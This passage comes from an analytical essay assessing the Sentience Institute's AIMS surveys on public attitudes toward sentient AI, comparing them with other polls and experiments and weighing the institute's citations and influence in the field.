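The Prolific participants were more familiar with AI. About 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the Ipsos sample. They were also more liberal and less religious. To see whether a Prolific sample could be corrected by also reweighting it to match the country on these characteristics, the researchers estimated how much of each gap came from differences in age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI. These differences explained about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. For mind perception, they should have given the Prolific sample the higher score, but its score was lower. The gaps therefore came mostly from factors the questionnaire didn't measure.

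The comparison shows that the choice of platform can change a headline figure by nine points, which is more than support for the ban rose in three years. It doesn't prove that the Ipsos figures are correct. Both samples consist of people who sign up to answer questions online, and nobody has an independent count of how many Americans believe in sentient AI. Careless respondents could inflate a minority belief, and one platform may have more of them than the other.

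The lesson applies to any Prolific study that reports what share of the public believes something, including much of the institute's own work. It matters less for experiments, where researchers compare randomly assigned groups from the same pool. Even if everyone in the pool starts out less concerned about AI, the difference between the groups can still be accurate, as long as people outside it would react to the treatment in much the same way.

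### What other surveys found

This affects one large survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025). In May 2024 they asked 838 American adults recruited through Prolific and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about "subjective experience", or consciousness. They analysed responses from 825 of the adults.

Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for a ban. Among the public, 31 per cent agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41 per cent disagreed. Their use of Prolific explains only part of the contrast with AIMS, since 57 per cent of Prolific users supported a ban when the institute surveyed them. Dreksler and colleagues also offered a neutral midpoint and counted the people who chose it, while AIMS has no midpoint and excludes those with no opinion. Counting only people who took a side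 raises support for the government ban to 43 per cent, still well below the institute's 57 per cent. The remaining gap may depend on who would impose the restriction. When the statement was that developers should never choose to build such systems, 41 per cent of the public agreed and 31 per cent disagreed. Only 17 per cent of AI researchers agreed that developers should refrain.

The surveys agree more closely on legal status. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults about legal personhood and the right to bring a lawsuit. About a third would grant these to sentient AI in at least some cases, not far from the 37.7 per cent in AIMS who supported legal rights. Sentient AI had the lowest figure of the nine groups in Martínez and Winter's survey, which included animals, the environment and corporations. Respondents to AIMS and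 to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues also ranked sentient AIs below animals and the environment. Three surveys with different questions produced this ranking, which makes it more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Five years, or 30 per cent by 2034?

The forecasts look harder to reconcile. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median guess was that AIs would be sentient in five years. A year later, the public's median answer to Dreksler and colleagues was a 30 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034. The definitions make the difference harder to explain, since anything sentient is also conscious and sentient AI therefore can't arrive before conscious AI.

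Most of the explanation lies in the questions. AIMS respondents had to guess a number of years. The researchers counted "it has already happened" as zero and dropped everyone who answered "never". Suppose that, out of ten people, two say it has already happened, three say never, and the others say 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years. Without the three who said never, the median is 5 years. If they are included and "never" is ranked as later than any number of years, the median falls between 10 and 20.

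Dreksler and colleagues included the sceptics, who could give a low probability or zero. Someone who thinks that AI will probably never be conscious, but that it will happen soon if it ever does, could also guess "five years" in one survey and "30 per cent by 2034" in the other without contradicting themselves.

Question format affected the answers even within one survey. Dreksler and colleagues gave some respondents a date and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a date. In the first group, the public's median was 60 per cent by 2100. In the second, who could not answer "never", the median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2075. In the AIMS survey, the median forecast was ten years in 2021 and later fell to five. The institute's 2023 report described this drop as not statistically significant, but its main AIMS paper later called it significant.

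*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of the narrowest group of forecasters, 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The table gives their median probabilities that AI will have subjective experience, except in the last row, which covers any computer system.

| Group | Respondents | Nearer date | By 2100 |
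|---|---|---|---|
| American public (Dreksler and colleagues) | 825 | 30% by 2034 | 60% |
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | 582 | 25% by 2034 | 70% |
| Selected experts (Caviola and Saad) | 67 | 20% by 2030 | 65% |

The estimates are strikingly similar, but this probably makes them look more reliable than they are. Only 6.2 per cent of the AI researchers invited took part, although the email did not reveal the topic, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views on it. Caviola and Saad recruited their experts partly through digital minds research groups and acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously, which would push the estimates up. But they also told participants to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, a stricter test that should push the estimates down. Dreksler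 and colleagues say their forecasts are more useful for understanding present attitudes than for predicting technology.

### Experiments on what makes people care

Surveys can't easily show why people give one AI more consideration than another, so the institute runs experiments in which it varies the description of an AI and compares people's reactions. Its earlier work and that of other psychologists suggest that helpful behaviour increases moral concern for an AI, as do human-like looks, emotion and independence. Harris and Anthis had noted the last three in their review.

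Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tried to separate autonomy from sentience in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, because stories about AI often give it both. They ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze came through the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards. Other participants read that Corion could neither act autonomously nor feel. Everyone then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AIs in general.

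The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. People who read that Corion had feelings also thought it was much more able to control itself and set its own goals, although the text didn't mention this. People who read that it was autonomous also thought it had more feeling, but this effect was smaller.

The third and fourth experiments combined the two descriptions in all four possible ways. Sentience had a much larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people saw in Corion. Pauketat and colleagues also conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, but the evidence for this is less consistent. The effect of sentience was clearly larger in the third experiment but only modestly larger in the fourth, which was the largest experiment. In the first two, autonomy had the bigger effect on whether people thought AIs should be treated well.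 Giving Corion both qualities rather than one also did little to raise moral consideration. The main difference was that participants showed the least concern when Corion had neither.

Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that included it, though the effects were small. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where participants were told nothing about autonomy and may have assumed that a sentient AI would also act autonomously. It had no such effect in the later experiments, which specified whether the AI was autonomous. If survey respondents make the same assumption, some of the support for banning sentient AI may be opposition to autonomous AI. The experiments don't confirm this, however. Autonomy never changed support for bans, and sentience raised it in one experiment, lowered it in another and then had no effect.

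These experiments used one imaginary assistant, and most surveys ask about "AI" as a single thing, so the institute has also compared how people perceive the minds and moral standing of 14 AI and 12 non-AI entities. In a review of this kind of research, Pauketat and colleagues report that people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, and tend to think systems such as ChatGPT are more capable of doing wrong than of being wronged. Similarly, when Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that definitely had subjective experience, strong majorities said such systems should be accountable for their actions, while support was lowest for giving them autonomy or civil rights such as the vote.

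## Citations, collaborations and judgements of influence

Quoting a figure is the least demanding way to use the institute's work. Researchers can also reanalyse its data or use its findings to decide what to study next, and a company or government can change a decision because of the work. Writers on AI welfare quote AIMS figures fairly often, but there is much less evidence of the other uses. A citation count would not show this difference, because it would give a passing footnote the same weight as a new research programme.

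### Quoted figures

Four texts on digital minds use AIMS figures. The philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin used the 2023 survey in *Digital minds: Importance and key research questions*, an agenda for the field. Caviola used it in *AI rights will divide us* (2024), an essay about the political conflict that may be coming, and 80,000 Hours used it in its career guide. The fourth, *Introduction and background*, opens a 2024 forum series on whether AI will be conscious and whether people will believe that it is.

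| Text | What it takes from the institute | What respondents with an opinion said in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mogensen and colleagues | 71.1% for treating sentient AIs with respect, 57.4% for welfare standards | The same |
| *AI rights will divide us* | 38% for granting "AIs" legal rights | 37.7% for "sentient robots/AIs", 26.8% for "robots/AIs" |
| 80,000 Hours | Nearly 70% for banning sentient AI | 69.5% in the supplement, 61.5% in the main survey |
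| *Introduction and background* | "Many people" think AI could never be conscious | 23.8% said AI could never be sentient |

Mogensen and colleagues quote the figures correctly but draw a doubtful contrast. They find AIMS "more optimistic" than the survey by Martínez and Winter, in which about a third of respondents favoured legal personhood for sentient AI. But respect and welfare standards are easier to support than personhood, and the two surveys nearly match on legal rights, so the difference comes mainly from the choice of question.

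Caviola's essay left out the word "sentient", which makes Americans look more generous towards AI in general than they are. The word also seems to affect support for welfare standards. 80,000 Hours reports that around 43 per cent supported standards for all AIs, compared with around 57 per cent for sentient AIs. In June 2026 Caviola directed readers to a revised version that better reflects his current views.

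The 80,000 Hours guide refers to the institute's "2023 survey", but the institute ran two that year, and the main survey found less support for a ban than the supplement did. Mixing the two probably also explains an apparent slip in the guide. The main text says 76 per cent of respondents thought AI sentience was possible or weren't sure, whereas a note gives about 74 per cent. The first figure matches the main survey, in which 23.8 per cent said "never", and the note attributes the second to the supplement.

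The forum series overstates its source's findings the most. More respondents thought sentient AI was possible (38 per cent) than impossible (23.8 per cent). The question was also about sentience, which is narrower than consciousness, so if respondents were consistent, no more than 23.8 per cent held the view that the series attributes to "many people".

Most of these errors are small, and writers could avoid them by quoting the question along with the percentage.

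### The survey that others cite instead

Some writers cite a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, rather than AIMS, to show that the public already sees AI as conscious. They surveyed 300 people, and 67 per cent attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. In the institute's 2023 supplement, only 10.5 per cent thought ChatGPT was sentient.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the questions concern different properties, and someone who attributes a little consciousness to ChatGPT may not answer "yes" to a direct question. But summaries of the study differ in how much they claim. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Long, Sebo and others, describes a majority willing to attribute "some chance of consciousness" to language models. Colombatto, a professor at the University of Waterloo, made a much stronger claim in a university announcement,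 where she said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

Critics of AI welfare use the same study. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, link to it when they write that people, and heavy users especially, "increasingly" see AI as conscious. A single survey can show that heavy users are more inclined to see consciousness in AI, but not that this view is becoming more common. AIMS tracks opinion over time, and the share of its respondents who thought sentient AI already existed barely changed between 2021 and 2024. Opinion may have changed since then, so Naaman and Pasquale could be right about 2026.

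Their argument makes polling more important than they acknowledge. They think that no test can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that society should choose not to treat it as conscious, to protect human rights. If this is society's choice, then people's current views, and how firmly they hold them, are directly relevant.

Other recent critics rely on different evidence. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects that Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its own moral status and then treats that uncertainty as informative. He also argues that training Claude to have human-like qualities makes it appear to have a self, and that consciousness is probably biological. None of these objections depends on what the public believes.

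In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting AI almost any rights would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They predict in their introduction that pressure for such rights "will continually increase" as AI becomes better, more human-like and more widespread, and as commitment to AI welfare grows, but they give no polling figures there. The AIMS survey offers a partial check, with support for granting legal rights to sentient AIs at 37.2 per cent in 2021 and 37.7 per cent in 2023. These figures don't refute the prediction, because pressure can also come from companies and small groups of activists, but they do count against the idea that public support was already climbing.

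### Reanalysing the data

The institute makes its survey data easy to reuse. Pauketat and colleagues put the first wave's data in a public repository and told readers how to cite it, and the institute later published the 2023 data too. An outsider could, for example, recalculate every percentage with the "no opinion" answers included, or test whether people who talk to chatbots differ from those who don't.

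The best-known further analysis of AIMS data comes partly from the institute itself. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Justin Bullock and collaborators used AIMS to study how trust and perceived risk affect people's views on regulating AI, and found broad support for regulation. *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, a directory compiled by the British charity PRISM, lists the collaborators as Pauketat and Anthis, who had also worked with Bullock on the 2023 supplement. Someone who read only the newsletter entry could easily take the study for independent work.

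Because of the co-authorship, the paper isn't evidence that outsiders found the data worth analysing, though its analysis is no less sound. Mogensen and colleagues, Caviola and 80,000 Hours are more independent, but they quoted published percentages and did no new analysis of the answers. I would give more weight to a single paper by researchers with no ties to the institute who had downloaded the data and found something it had missed.

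### Research agendas

It is harder to tell whether the institute has changed what other people study. Mogensen and colleagues write that it would be useful to know more about public attitudes and how they might change, but their list of priority topics covers other questions, including how to test AI for consciousness, what would make an artificial experience pleasant or unpleasant, whether consciousness requires biology, and whether it would be wrong to create a mind that is happy to serve. They say the list reflects their training in the philosophy of mind and ethics. They also define a digital mind as a conscious individual, rather than using the institute's broader definition, which is based on appearances.

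The institute also supported a 2022 paper on digital suffering by Saad, who co-wrote the agenda, and Adam Bradley. Mogensen and colleagues cite it twice, once for the warning that such suffering could soon exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth. But Saad is citing his own work, and he might well have written the paper without the institute's help.

The forum series uses the institute's ideas more than the "many people" line suggests. Its authors express the risk of AI suffering as a product:

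net suffering risk = P(C) × n × d

The risk depends on the probability that a type of AI is conscious, P(C), the number of such systems, n, and how badly they might suffer, d. The series cites a 2021 piece by Ladak, along with Sebo and the philosopher Leonard Dung, for the point that the risk can be large even when P(C) is small. If P(C) is 1 per cent and n is a billion, the expected number of conscious systems is ten million, provided that all of them are conscious or none are. The series also cites Anthis and Ladak for the worry that people might recognise AI consciousness and still not care enough to act on it. The institute supplied part of the argument, but it shares the credit with others.

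Caviola's essay is the most suggestive case. Caviola cites two other studies by institute researchers, on what leads people to give AIs moral consideration and how much people differ in this, discusses "substratism", the prejudice that the institute studies, and thanks Ladak, Pauketat and Saad among about fifty people. By then, Caviola and colleagues had run their own survey of the American public and AI researchers, published by Dreksler and others. AIMS may have influenced its design or shown that such a survey was worth running. But Caviola doesn't say so in the essay, and anyone who already expected AI rights to become a divisive political issue would have had reason enough to poll people about it.

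*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* shows less sign of the institute's influence. One footnote cites Ladak (2024) with five other works on the danger of wrongly denying moral status and on how to act when moral status is uncertain. Ladak (2024) is probably the paper on what would qualify an AI for moral standing, which PRISM lists under the institute with the date 2023. The report cites no work with Anthis as first author, and its acknowledgements include none of the main AIMS paper's authors. It does recommend that companies seek public as well as expert input on how to treat AI systems, and surveys such as AIMS could supply some of the public input.

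Eleos set out five priorities for AI welfare research in 2025, which the Digital Minds Newsletter summarised. They were practical interventions, cooperation between humans and AI, using AI progress to speed up welfare research, standard welfare evaluations, and credible communication. Knowing what the public believes would help with credible communication, but measuring public opinion was not one of the five.

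### Calls, a summit and shared authors

The Sentience Institute also tried to bring researchers together. On 7 July 2022 it hosted what it called the first call between organisations working on digital minds. It planned two a year and expected to be joined by these six groups:

- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford
- the Legal Priorities Project
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
- the Center on Long-Term Risk
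- the Center for Reducing Suffering
- Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal

That October the institute co-organised the Summit on AI in Society at the University of Chicago, where Anthis was a doctoral student. Participants included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. A panel on AI and nonhumans included David Gunkel, whose social-relational approach the institute's 2021 review had covered. The institute also interviewed the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the psychologist Kurt Gray for its podcast.

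This shows that a tiny organisation could get prominent people's attention, but not what they did afterwards. The institute's 2022 summary lists the groups it expected on the calls but no joint projects that came from them. The Future of Humanity Institute has since closed. Outreach took only about 10 per cent of the $154,362 the institute had spent by November 2022, or roughly $15,000, mostly for staff time on the podcast and the first call.

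Research collaborations are easier to verify. Pauketat and colleagues thanked David Moss, Alexander Saeri and Daniel Shank for advice on the methods of the first AIMS survey. Shank later co-authored the experiments on autonomy and sentience. Moss is now principal research director at Rethink Priorities, which gives the two organisations a personal link. But his advice on a questionnaire in 2021 is not evidence that the institute influenced the consciousness model that Rethink Priorities published five years later.

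Saad's career may be the institute's most important contribution to the field. He became a senior research fellow at Oxford, wrote the agenda with Mogensen and Butlin, surveyed experts with Caviola and now helps edit the Digital Minds Newsletter. It is hard to say how much credit the institute deserves for this. It employed him early, when few organisations were hiring for such work, but a philosopher with his interests could probably have entered the field another way.

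### Decisions

A changed decision would be the strongest evidence of influence, and other groups in the field have some evidence of this kind. The Digital Minds Newsletter notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI lists risks to non-human welfare among those companies should consider. It links this to recommendations from people at the nonprofits Anima International and Sentient Futures and from the researcher Adrià Moret, among others. Agreement between a recommendation and a rule doesn't prove that one caused the other, but in this case there is at least a consultation, a proposal and a matching text.

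Anthropic's work on model welfare also traces back to Eleos. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* explains the company's new research programme by pointing to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report by experts including the philosopher David Chalmers, and says that Anthropic supported an early project behind the report. The institute's only link to this history is the footnote citing Ladak, which is too little to credit it with any part of Anthropic's decision.

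Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, and in AIMS most people with an opinion opposed legal rights even for sentient AIs. This agreement doesn't show that AIMS influenced legislators, who could oppose legal personhood for software without having seen a poll about it. A committee report, speech or witness's testimony that relied on AIMS would be better evidence of influence.

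### Funders, guides and directories

The grants from Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggest that at least two grantmakers thought the institute's work promising, but they don't show what it achieved. The institute's staff have said that fundraising is difficult because their work falls between animal advocacy and longtermism, and their approach is not well established in either. They also said at the time that they received a good amount of funding and mainly wanted to hire more of their strong applicants. In early 2022 the institute had 98 applicants for research posts and hired two. Weak fundraising may therefore reflect the institute's position between two groups of donors as much as any doubt about its research.

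Guides to the field give the institute a minor place. The PRISM directory includes it among the nonprofits and lists four of its papers, but the directory aims to record who is active, so an entry is not an endorsement. 80,000 Hours relies on AIMS for its account of public opinion, but the people it suggests contacting include researchers at Eleos, Rethink Priorities, Anthropic and several universities, and nobody from the institute. Parrack's reading guide *Digital Minds*, updated in May 2026, recommends no institute work in its quickstart or general introductory lists. Those lists consist mostly of work on whether AI systems could be conscious and what would follow, and the guide treats public attitudes as a more specialised topic in a separate section. It does recommend the 80,000 Hours guide, so newcomers may see the AIMS figures there without reading the survey.

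The institute describes its reception more favourably, saying in 2022 that academics had written to say they found its research useful. That is believable, but academics who write in with praise are a self-selected group, and the institute didn't say what they had used the research for.

### Being early

The institute's best claim to influence is that it took up the subject in 2020, before most of the field. Other researchers were also polling the public. Lima and colleagues (2020) released a study of public views on AI and robot rights that August, and described it as the first of its kind. Martínez and Winter published their survey in October 2021, a month before AIMS fieldwork began. The institute calls AIMS the first nationally representative longitudinal survey on its subject. Others had already asked Americans about rights for sentient AI, but the institute's innovation was to repeat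 the survey over time.

The institute's historical research also suggests that later work need not derive from its own. Its 2022 history of AI rights research identified several lines of academic work that seldom cited one another until the 2010s. If scholars could reach the subject independently, a later paper that resembles the institute's work may have come from one of these other lines. In 2025, for example, Caviola, Sebo and the philosopher Jonathan Birch published an article on what the treatment of animals suggests about how society will respond to AI consciousness. The institute had also moved from studying animals to studying AI, but Sebo and Birch had each written about animal minds and could have made the connection themselves.

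Publicity about LaMDA and then ChatGPT would also have drawn people to the subject. A psychologist who began studying it in 2023 might have done so after reading AIMS, or after talking to a chatbot.

Starting early did give the institute answers from before ChatGPT that nobody can now go back and collect.
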